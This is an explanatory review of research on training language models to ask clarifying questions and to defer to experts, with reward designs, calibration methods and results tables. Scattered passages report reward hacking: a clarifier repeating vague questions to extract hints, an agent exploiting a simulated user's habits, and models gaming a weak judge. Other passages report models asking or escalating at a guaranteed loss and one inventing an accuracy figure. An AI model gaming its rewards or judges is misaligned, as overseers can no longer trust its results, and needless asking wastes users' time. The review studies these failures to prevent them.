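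A reference model that stays fixed during training calculates the probabilities, reading the dialogue once with the user's reply and once without it. If the model being trained calculated them instead, the same question and reply could receive different rewards as the model was updated.

Li and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the set of financial queries that Berant and colleagues also used.

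| Version | F1, all queries | F1 where the model asked | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Model in training does the scoring | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

Without the bonus, the model rarely asked, and about twice as many of its questions failed. Sometimes it answered its own question instead of waiting for the user, and sometimes it restated the query without asking anything. Information gain had a smaller effect on the 7-billion-parameter model than on a 3-billion-parameter one. Without information gain, the smaller model still asked about as often, but its F1 score after asking fell to nearly zero.

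Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the F1 score fell to about 0.70, below the 0.736 of the version with no bonus. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none, so scores may vary between runs by about as much as the 0.05 difference between the versions with and without information gain. The differences in how often the models ask are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

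Only 16% of PACIFIC queries are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table about three out of five of the full method's questions would be unnecessary. But the reward doesn't always lead to so many unnecessary questions. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B the same way, it asked on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones, so only about one question in six would be unnecessary. The trained Qwen model also asked on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the items in two general-knowledge tests it hadn't seen in training.

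A model could exploit a reward for information gain by asking the user for the answer. If it asked "What was the loss in 2019?" and the simulated user replied with the figure, the probability of the correct answer would rise more than it would after any clarification. Li and colleagues therefore told GPT-4o, which played the user, that it didn't know the answer and must never mention amounts or computed values. It could give only the one detail the model asked for, in under 20 words, and had to respond to vague questions by asking the model to be specific.

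The simulated user must also reply accurately. When a 7-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the F1 score was nearly the same, at 0.783. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked on only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the intended meaning every time and the 3-billion-parameter model only once. If a user who wants research costs answers "marketing", even the right question can produce a negative gain. Real users also make mistakes, and Li and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with them.

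### Questions for agents that use tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply the idea to agents that look up orders and change bookings for customers. These tasks don't end in a short answer whose probability a model can calculate, so the researchers use a description of everything the customer wants instead. After each action by the agent, a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters, the clarifier, reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward for asking is the rise in that description's average log-probability per token, and its reward for not asking is 0.

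In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the exchange, which the customer has already said, the average log-probability falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If it asks about the payment method instead, the customer gives the card number, the average rises to −2.62 and the reward is 0.65. Training directly compares these two questions with staying silent, which gets a higher reward than the redundant question. The clarifier can therefore learn from the reward when to ask as well as what to ask, without labels for ambiguous cases.

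Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it with five different agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They report that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points, while the average conversation grew by only 0.3 steps from 24.6. But their results for the individual agents average 27.0%, so the gain is closer to 3.4 points. On average, each agent completed fewer than three additional airline tasks and fewer than two additional retail tasks.

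Missing information explains few of these agents' failures. One agent, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks without the clarifier, 17.8% with it, and 18.0% when the customer stated everything at the start. The clarifier therefore gave this agent nearly all the improvement that better information could.

Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier with scores from a language model that ranked its questions by quality and relevance. It matched the information-gain version on retail tasks, at 18.3%, but reached 8.0% on airline tasks, where the information-gain version reached 17.3%. This suggests that a question can rank well with a language model without helping the agent.

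Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the log-probability after the reply without subtracting the log-probability before it. Average success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%, which is hard to interpret because the log-probability before the reply is the same for every question in a group, and subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the advantages. The two rewards should therefore train the model the same way, unless the experiment scored silence differently. If it didn't, the five-point gap reflects variation between training runs, which would also weaken the comparison with the judge.

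Deng and colleagues had the clarifier calculate its own rewards as it trained, because they wanted the rewards to reflect what that model can infer. Its rewards rose steadily, with no sign of the collapse in performance that Li and colleagues found when they also let the model in training score itself. Deng and colleagues didn't try a frozen scorer, so the evidence for freezing comes from a single comparison in the CIGAsk experiments.

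An overly helpful simulated customer caused a clearer problem. In early experiments, the clarifier learned to repeat vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These earned high rewards because the simulated customer answered each one by revealing the next part of its goal. Deng and colleagues then had the simulated customer answer such questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" during training. They still used the more helpful version for testing, so the results don't show how the clarifier would do with customers who volunteer less.

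*InfoPO* (2026) identifies a similar risk in rewarding questions by how much the reply changes the agent's likely next action. A broad question that draws a long reply could cause a large change without supplying anything the task needs. To check for this, *InfoPO* compares the gains from generic openers with those from questions about a specific detail, such as an order number.

A simulated user can also be too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with two versions of the same simulated user, one whose replies varied little and one whose replies varied more. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training, but its ability to complete tasks declined. It had learned to exploit the user's habits, for example by using phrases that drew out extra hints. More varied replies reduced the problem.

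### Checking questions against a list

Zhao and colleagues use a checklist instead of a probability. A language model removes details from a question, as in their chest-pain example, and lists the removed details as checkpoints that the model in training should ask about. In a second set of queries, the user confidently makes false claims, and the checkpoints are the claims the model must correct.

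A larger model, the judge, reads each message, decides whether it is a question or a final answer, and marks which checkpoints a question covers. The rewards are:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about no checkpoint | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some checkpoints | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all checkpoints | 1 |
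| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Asks another question | −2 |

These rewards lack some of the protections that information gain provides. If the rewards add up across turns, two questions that each cover half the checkpoints earn 1.6 in total, while one question that covers them all earns 1. Asking about the same checkpoint twice also earns 0.8 each time. The turn limit keeps such gains small. The formula also penalizes any final answer before the last turn, even a correct one.

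Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rewards and tested it on 400 incomplete queries, allowing up to three turns. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave only after resolving every checkpoint rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Prompting the untrained model to ask before answering raised accuracy to only 49.1% and the share to 50.3%, so training did more than make the model ask.

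The paper doesn't report the average number of turns, but a stricter test allowed only two turns and required the first to contain only questions. The trained model answered 27.1% of these queries correctly, compared with 1.8% before training and 5.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference comes from following the format, because general-purpose models often broke the rule by answering in the first turn.

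After training, the model asked a question when it already had everything on the checklist in 3.0% of the three-turn conversations, up from 0.3%. A model trained on the false claims did this in 46.3% of conversations about such claims. These rates exclude queries that were complete from the start. On IN3, another test, the untrained model answered every clear task directly, while the model trained on incomplete queries answered 62.5% of them directly. The published percentages fit a set of only eight clear tasks, so the drop may come from three tasks. Still, one would expect a drop when the reward penalizes early answers and every training query has a gap.

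The simulated user was instructed to reveal only what the model explicitly asked for, so a vague question would not get all the information. A more serious weakness is that the same frozen model served as the judge in training, simulated the user and graded the tests. A trained model could learn to give answers this judge accepts instead of correct ones.

Some of the results look suspicious for this reason. On complete questions from a medical exam, the accuracy of the model trained on false claims rose from 65.3% to 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Its accuracy on mathematics problems, where answers are easier to verify, fell from 76% to 72%. Training on medical questions could explain part of the medical gain, but such a high score for a 7-billion-parameter model needs confirmation from a different judge.

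In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a weak 3-billion-parameter judge learned to exploit it by asking superfluous clarifying questions, repeating earlier turns and writing very long replies. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits but led to new ones. The same tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

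### Relevance and whether the user can answer

A question about missing information can still be a poor one if the information hardly affects the task or the user doesn't know it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured both problems for software repair in *Asking What Matters*. They took issues, the reports in which users describe bugs or request changes, and divided the information in them into six categories, such as error messages, steps to reproduce the fault and software versions.

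To find out which categories matter, they removed one to three from each issue and gave the result to a coding agent. Across 700 such cases, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issue to 23.7%. They then trained a model to predict success from the remaining categories and calculated each category's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the categories.

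Suppose there are two categories of information, the error message and the steps to reproduce the fault. The agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the steps, and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5 points. The steps add 5 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 7.5 points.

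In the real data, error information had the highest value, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned the values into weights, from 0.34 for error information to 0.065 for external references.

A question counted as answerable if its answer was missing from the shortened issue but present in the original. Users can usually supply an error log, a version number or a short script that shows the fault. They are less likely to know the order in which the program runs its internal components.

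They used these results to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before the coding agent starts work. Rewarding it for the agent's success would have meant running the agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions. A judge instead scores each set in four stages, and each stage blocks a different way of earning an easy reward:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the shortened issue. Without this stage, a model that reads "the build fails with exit code 1" could ask for the exit code, which a user can always answer.
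2. Diversity is the share of questions that don't resemble the others in the set or those for other issues. It discourages stock questions that suit almost any bug report.
3. Answerability is the share of questions that the original issue answers. It discourages questions about internal details that the user can't see.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the categories that the questions cover. It discourages questions about details that are often missing but matter little.

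A set of questions that fails one stage gets no reward and doesn't go on to the next. A set that passes every stage gets the average of the four scores as its reward. Because every score is a share or an average, adding a question raises the reward only if that question is better than the ones already in the set. This gives the model a reason to ask few questions without an explicit penalty for each one.

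The table shows the results on 250 shortened issues from the test set.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | n/a |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 percentage points comes from three issues, too few to show that it is better. It recovered about three quarters of the success that the agent lost when information was missing. About 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, which probably helped it do as well with fewer questions. But of the three questions it asked per issue, nearly two had no answer in the original report.

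When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the relevance stage, success fell to 32.0%. Without the answerability stage, it fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They attribute the larger drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. That explanation is incomplete, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, and a similar share were answerable, yet the agent solved 29.6% of issues with its help.

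To reduce the risk that CLARITI merely learned to please its judge, the researchers used Qwen3 32B as the judge in training and GPT-5 in testing, and took the training issues from different software projects than the test issues. They also measured whether the agent's code passes the project's tests, which doesn't depend on any judge's opinion of the questions. But GPT-5 still wrote the shortened test issues and answered the questions about them.

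The simulated user can't answer every sensible question, which makes this test more realistic than one in which it can. But the simulated user knows only what the original issue contains, so the test counts a request for any other command output as unanswerable, even though a real user could often run the command and send the output.

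## Letting a confidence estimate decide when to ask

The rewards described so far build the decision to ask into the model's parameters, so a developer who wants a different threshold for asking usually has to train the model again. Alternatively, the model can output an answer and an estimate of its chance of being right, and ordinary code can send the question to a person or a stronger model if the estimate is below a set threshold. The developer can then change the threshold without retraining the model.

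*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) arrives at Chow's rule for a model that can act on its own prediction or escalate the decision to a person. Under this rule, if a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, the model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A model that overstates its chances by 10 percentage points will act whenever its true chance is above 65%.

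Models left to choose their own threshold choose very different ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a prediction would be in each case. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. When the researchers withheld the accuracy, the models' escalation rates implied that they overestimated themselves in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation.

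### Where the estimate comes from

Language models already have some usable information about their own accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence at first predicted later abstention. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern of internal activity typical of confident answers reduced abstention, and subtracting it increased abstention.

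For a multiple-choice question, a program can read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the options. This confidence is often too high. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant and then converts the results back into probabilities. If a model gives four options 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a constant of 2 lowers the first to 0.64 and raises the others, but keeps their order. The developer picks the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers.

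This doesn't work as well for longer answers, because a model that reasons in writing has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final words, which inflates their probability. The model can instead state its confidence as a number. Training that rewards only calibration can produce empty answers with a confidence of 0, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* rewards correctness and calibration together:

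R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right. At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1.

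The squared penalty matters because it can't exceed 1. A logarithmic penalty also favors honest statements of confidence, but it has no upper limit. Under it, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of about −0.07, even when the model states a confidence of 0.6. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

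*Beyond Binary Rewards* used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Some questions lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The table compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with this reward and one trained for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score about 0.5.

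| Test questions | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration error on HotpotQA is very low, but a rule for asking depends at least as much on separation, which is how well the confidence estimates distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 62% for every question would have almost no calibration error, but any threshold would make it ask about every question or none. The separation of 0.69 is well below 1.0, the level at which a threshold could catch every mistake without a needless request. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error of 0.21 is large enough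 to shift the effective threshold substantially.

GRPO can make such estimates worse when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect, and rewarded it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 or less without the division. To see why, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 0.70 and 0.95. Compared with the 0.70 prediction, the 0.95 prediction earns a lower reward on average, because it loses much more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does. But the division makes its advantage +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.4.

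Their experiments concern outcomes that vary by chance. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, proves that the division can also make predictions too cautious. The damage is avoidable, because *Beyond Binary Rewards* used a modified form of GRPO and still got good calibration on its own task.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* drops the division for a related purpose. Its model is given a confidence target in the prompt and decides whether to answer without an outside rule. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore serve several targets, though at 0.9 its accuracy was about 9 points below the target.

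### Learning when the expert is better

Using a single confidence threshold assumes that help is equally good on every question. Learning to defer removes this assumption by also estimating how likely the expert is to be right on each question. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If consulting the expert costs c, the system should defer when p < e − c. This is the earlier rule for a paid expert, except that e is now the expert's chance of being right on that particular question.

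One method trains a classifier, a model that chooses among a fixed set of labels, with an additional output that means "defer to an expert". Each training example includes the right label and the expert's own decision. Training raises the probability of the right label and, if the expert was right, the probability of deferring. Suppose that for some kind of X-ray the best label is right 60% of the time and the expert 80%. With enough data, the label's output settles at 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 and the deferral output at 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 50% of the time, the outputs would be 0.40 and 0.33, and the system would answer.

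A developer could instead train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, it fits a compromise across both groups and probably separates the labels in neither. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. In the earlier *Predict Responsibly* (2017), classifiers that learned to defer were also more accurate than classifiers with an ordinary reject option at every rate of deferral.

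That advantage comes from changing the model that answers, so a developer who can't retrain a large language model can only compare p with e − c. The method also needs a record of the expert's decisions on many examples, and a new record for each new expert. With several experts, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each one's fee to their expected error and chooses the expert with the lowest total. An expert who errs 20% of the time and charges 0.02 has a total of 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 of an expert who errs 10% of the time and charges 0.15.

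### Asking when more than one option remains

The methods above all need reasonably accurate probabilities. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, gives a guarantee even when the probabilities are poor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it for a robot that gets instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

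1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from a calibration set of scenarios with known right actions. For each scenario, the program records 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right action. With 400 scenarios and a permitted failure rate of 15%, it takes the 341st smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2. A new scenario's number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it is among the lowest 341 of 401 at least 85% of the time, and in those cases the right action is among the options kept. (Ren and colleagues adjust the cutoff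 so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration set they collected.)

The guarantee covers the average over scenarios. It doesn't promise an 85% chance of success on each task, and a robot could meet the target by doing very well on easy instructions and badly on hard ones. It also requires several conditions:

- New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a different one.
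- The person must always choose the right action when asked.
- The robot must recognize the objects correctly and carry out the chosen action successfully.

The last condition clearly mattered in a real office kitchen. With a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. Labeling the 400 single-step scenarios used for calibration took only about an hour and a half.

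The guarantee holds even when the probabilities are poor, but the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen scenarios, GPT-3.5 favored some option letters over others regardless of their content. It still met the target, but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. In a task of sorting several food items, the robot met a target of 75% by asking at least once in 92% of trials.

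KnowNo also doesn't penalize questions. The developer chooses how often the robot may fail, and that determines how many questions it asks. As a result, its decisions can be the opposite of those an asking threshold would produce. With a cutoff of 0.2, the robot asks if it gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.70 and the metal one 0.25, but acts without asking if it gives one option 0.30 and the other four 0.175 each. Ren and colleagues prove that good probabilities minimize the average number of options the robot keeps, but leave minimizing the number of questions for future work.

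### What models do when the prompt states the price

A language model might not need an outside rule if it could do the arithmetic itself. You et al. tested this on 2,291 questions, each under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and waiting charge. The expert was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, the fixed fee was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the additional charge for waiting ranged from 0 to 1.5 points. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whether it came from the model or the expert.

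At the highest penalty for waiting, asking earns at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, while even a wrong answer earns 0. All seven models still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Errors in measuring confidence can't explain this, because asking loses points however unsure the model is.

Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 increased requests by 12 to 14 percentage points in four of the seven models, although under the expected-score rule requests should have fallen by 10 to 16 points. The wording seems to be partly responsible. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised requests in five models, by up to 23 percentage points.

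You et al. also tested 46 models from nine developers, some on only 100 questions at each cost. At the highest cost, 28 of the models showed the failure, asking on clearly more than 5% of the questions, and 16 of those asked on clearly more than half. The other 18 models mostly or entirely avoided the loss, or had results too uncertain to tell.

In their main experiments, You and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the probabilities for the first character of the response, so the models could not write out "0.8 minus 1.5" before choosing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju provide evidence that writing out the reasoning first matters. They told models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

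| Model | Neither | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Reasoning helped most when the model was also given a cost to consider. The figures with more reasoning come from only 50 scenarios per condition, but the gains are large, so the rates that You and colleagues found may overstate how often the same models would make this mistake with reasoning on.

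Showing a model its calibrated confidence and the expected score for asking can make its own answers less accurate. When You et al. put both numbers in the prompt on a set of science questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell by between 6 and 36 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length had much less effect. Code can instead compare the two numbers after the model has answered, so that the comparison can't affect the answer.

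### Training on the expected score

You and colleagues also trained three small models to follow the expected-score rule. They first measured each model's confidence z on 800 training questions and kept those values fixed. The expected score for asking, A, is the expert's accuracy minus the costs. They compared three objectives:

- In supervised training, the label is "ask" if A is above z, and otherwise the model's own most probable answer. A difference of 0.01 produces the same label as a difference of 0.5.
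- With soft targets, the model learns a probability of asking that rises smoothly with A − z. It is one half when the two are equal, so close cases get a target near 50%.
- Confidence-anchored payoff training (CAPT) has no labels. It adjusts the model to increase s × A + (1 − s) × z, where s is a smooth measure of how strongly the model favors asking. If A is 0.7 and z is 0.5, raising s from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected score from 0.58 to 0.62.

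All three penalize changes to the model's answers, so that it learns when to ask without becoming worse at answering. CAPT also gives more weight to decisions with more at stake, because the benefit of changing s is proportional to the difference between A and z.

The researchers measured regret, the expected points lost by not making the better choice. On new questions with terms from the training range, regret fell by 59% to 87% across all three objectives, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

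The models also became less consistent. An expert who is right 80% of the time and costs 0.1 is worth the same as one who is right 95% of the time and costs 0.25. You et al. gave the models groups of three offers that were equivalent in this way. Before training, a model's three decisions differed in 5% to 10% of the groups, and afterwards in 11% to 31%. Training with soft targets gave the lowest rate for each model, at about 11% to 13%.

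This rise overstates the problem, because a model that ignores the terms and always asks is perfectly consistent, and the untrained models responded only weakly to the terms. Two comparison versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with a constant waiting cost and one with mismatched terms, disagreed in under 1% of groups but rarely changed their decision when the terms changed. The offers in the test also lay within about 0.1 points of the model's confidence, so each wrong decision lost little. Still, a model that applied the rule would treat equivalent offers alike, so the trained models evidently learned something less exact. When waiting costs rose above the training range, regret fell for two of the models but increased for SmolLM3-3B.

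DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got a cleaner result when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before deciding. It made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were left out of training. Training taught the model the arithmetic, but it still needed a reliable estimate of the prediction's accuracy, which the prompt supplied. When the prompt omitted that figure, the model made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

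### Moving the decision outside the model

In a separate experiment, You and colleagues let eight models answer 2,000 trivia questions themselves or consult Qwen3-32B, which had been right on 64% of earlier questions. They stored one answer to each question from each model and one from Qwen3-32B. A program then used the model's own answer if the model's calibrated confidence was above 0.64 minus the penalty for waiting, and Qwen3-32B's answer otherwise. In some conditions the penalty was for answering alone, described as battery use, and the program added it to 0.64 instead.

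Averaged over 18 conditions, the program earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models did with their own choices. Both used the same answers, so the whole gain came from better choices.

Confidence on individual questions contributed nothing to this gain. The program gained slightly more, 0.185 to 0.276 points, when it instead used each model's average accuracy on earlier questions. But with only that average, the program consults the expert on every question in a condition or on none.

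This is partly because, in 7 of the 18 conditions, the costs are so high that the rule makes the same choice whatever the confidence. The estimates were also weak. Gemma-4-E4B's calibrated confidence was 0.516 on every question, so the two versions of the rule are identical for that model. Another reason may be that the rule set the expert's chance of being right at 64% for every question, although questions that a small model gets wrong are probably harder for a larger one too. Learning to defer would estimate that chance separately for each question. The experiment therefore gives good reason to do the comparison in code, but little reason to obtain detailed confidence estimates in a setting like this.

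These results don't show what GRPO can do, because You and colleagues didn't train any model with it. The models that asked at a guaranteed loss had only the rules in a prompt to guide them, whereas a model trained with GRPO may never need to read a price. The program's gain was also over untrained models, so it doesn't show that an outside rule would beat a model that had learned when to ask. If a developer puts prices in the prompt during GRPO training, guaranteed losses and equivalent offers would be good tests of whether the model has learned to use them.

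CAPT is the closest of the three objectives to GRPO, since both maximize an average score. GRPO can reinforce a request for help only after the model samples one, but CAPT calculates its score from the model's probabilities and a fixed confidence estimate, so it can train a model to ask even if the model almost never does.

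## GRPO compared with other training methods on the same task

A developer who has examples of good decisions about when to ask could train a model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested whether GRPO does better by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each method on their shopping conversations.

### Finding the object a user means

In each conversation, a user mentions an item in a shop, such as "that jacket". The model sees a list of the items the user could mean, with their brands, prices, review scores, sizes and positions, but not their colors. It can name an item, which ends the conversation, or ask about one attribute. A program that is given the right item replies truthfully. Naming the right item earns 1, naming a wrong one earns −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The model can ask at most three questions.

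A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, and each question subtracts 0.1, so asking increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. With two items left, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The model should therefore nearly always keep asking until one item is left.

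The researchers work out how many questions each conversation needs with an oracle, a program that knows the right item and repeatedly asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining items until only one is left. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two, and 48 need three or more or can't be resolved. When no question is needed, the list contains only one item, so the model can tell from the list's length whether to ask, but deciding when to stop is harder.

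Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared four methods:

- In supervised training, the model imitates the oracle's choice at every step. Its 29,635 training conversations include 18,600 synthetic ones, made by shortening the lists in real conversations, because few real ones need several questions.
- GRPO compares four whole conversations per training case.
- ArCHer, a method for multi-turn tasks, also trains a critic, which estimates the reward that each possible message will lead to. In this version, the critic chooses between a question and an answer, and its estimates train the model that writes them.
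- BACE, the researchers' own method, leaves the supervised model unchanged. At each turn that model writes a question and an answer, and a small trained chooser picks one. BACE also tracks which items the replies have ruled out and gives the chooser this information.

The last three methods start from the supervised model and make one pass through about 11,000 real conversations. The table shows how often each method's model gave the correct answer after asking exactly as many questions as the oracle. Figures for the last three are averages over five runs.

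| Method | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed | Average reward, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.976 | 0.859 | 0.479 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 0.990 | 0.660 | 0.250 | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 0.983 | 0.623 | 0.200 | 0.918 |
| BACE | 0.978 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.940 |

On average, GRPO and ArCHer made the supervised model worse at conversations that need several questions. BACE and supervised training are nearly tied. They differ by one conversation among those that needed two questions and by four among those that needed three or more.

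### Why one GRPO run stopped asking second questions

After about 8,000 training conversations, one of the five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the test conversations that needed more. This run lowers GRPO's average. If the other four runs scored alike, the published mean and spread imply that they reached about 0.80 where two questions were needed, while the failed run reached about 0.08. Where three or more were needed, the runs varied much less, so the drop from 0.479 to 0.250 isn't due to one bad run.

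Khebour and Krishnaswamy don't establish why the run changed, but dividing by the standard deviation may have contributed. Suppose two items are left, and in a group of four conversations, one guesses while the other three ask another question and then answer correctly. The guess scores 0.1 more than the others if it is right and 1.9 less if it is wrong, so it loses 0.9 points on average. After the division, however, its advantage is +1.73 or −1.73, which averages to zero, so such groups don't discourage guessing. A few lucky guesses could then push a run toward stopping early, and groups in which all four conversations stop early can't reverse that shift.

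The most common mistake fits this explanation. In one conversation with eight possible jackets, the GRPO model asked about the brand, which left five, and then about the side of the scene, which left two. It then guessed wrong, while the supervised model asked a third question and found the right jacket.

Results on a smaller set of 960 conversations imply that one GRPO run asked no questions in ambiguous conversations, although every run asked in the ambiguous conversations of the main test. This difference is hard to explain because the paper describes both sets of results as coming from the same point in training.

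GRPO also updated the model far fewer times from the same conversations, only 38 to 66 compared with more than 5,600 for ArCHer and 28,000 for BACE. This is probably because two thirds of the training conversations list only one item, so all four outputs in a group name it and provide no training signal. BACE took 18 to 19 hours on one graphics processor, and GRPO took about 3.5. More updates might have improved GRPO's results or made the model stop asking in more runs.

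BACE has another advantage, because GRPO and ArCHer have to work out from the replies which items are left. In over 99% of its decisions, the trained chooser followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained. A developer who already tracks the remaining items could write that rule in a line of code. BACE's result is therefore better evidence for tracking what the replies rule out than for reinforcement learning. Training can also go wrong. At the end of one shorter run, the chooser answered 53% of ambiguous conversations without asking anything.

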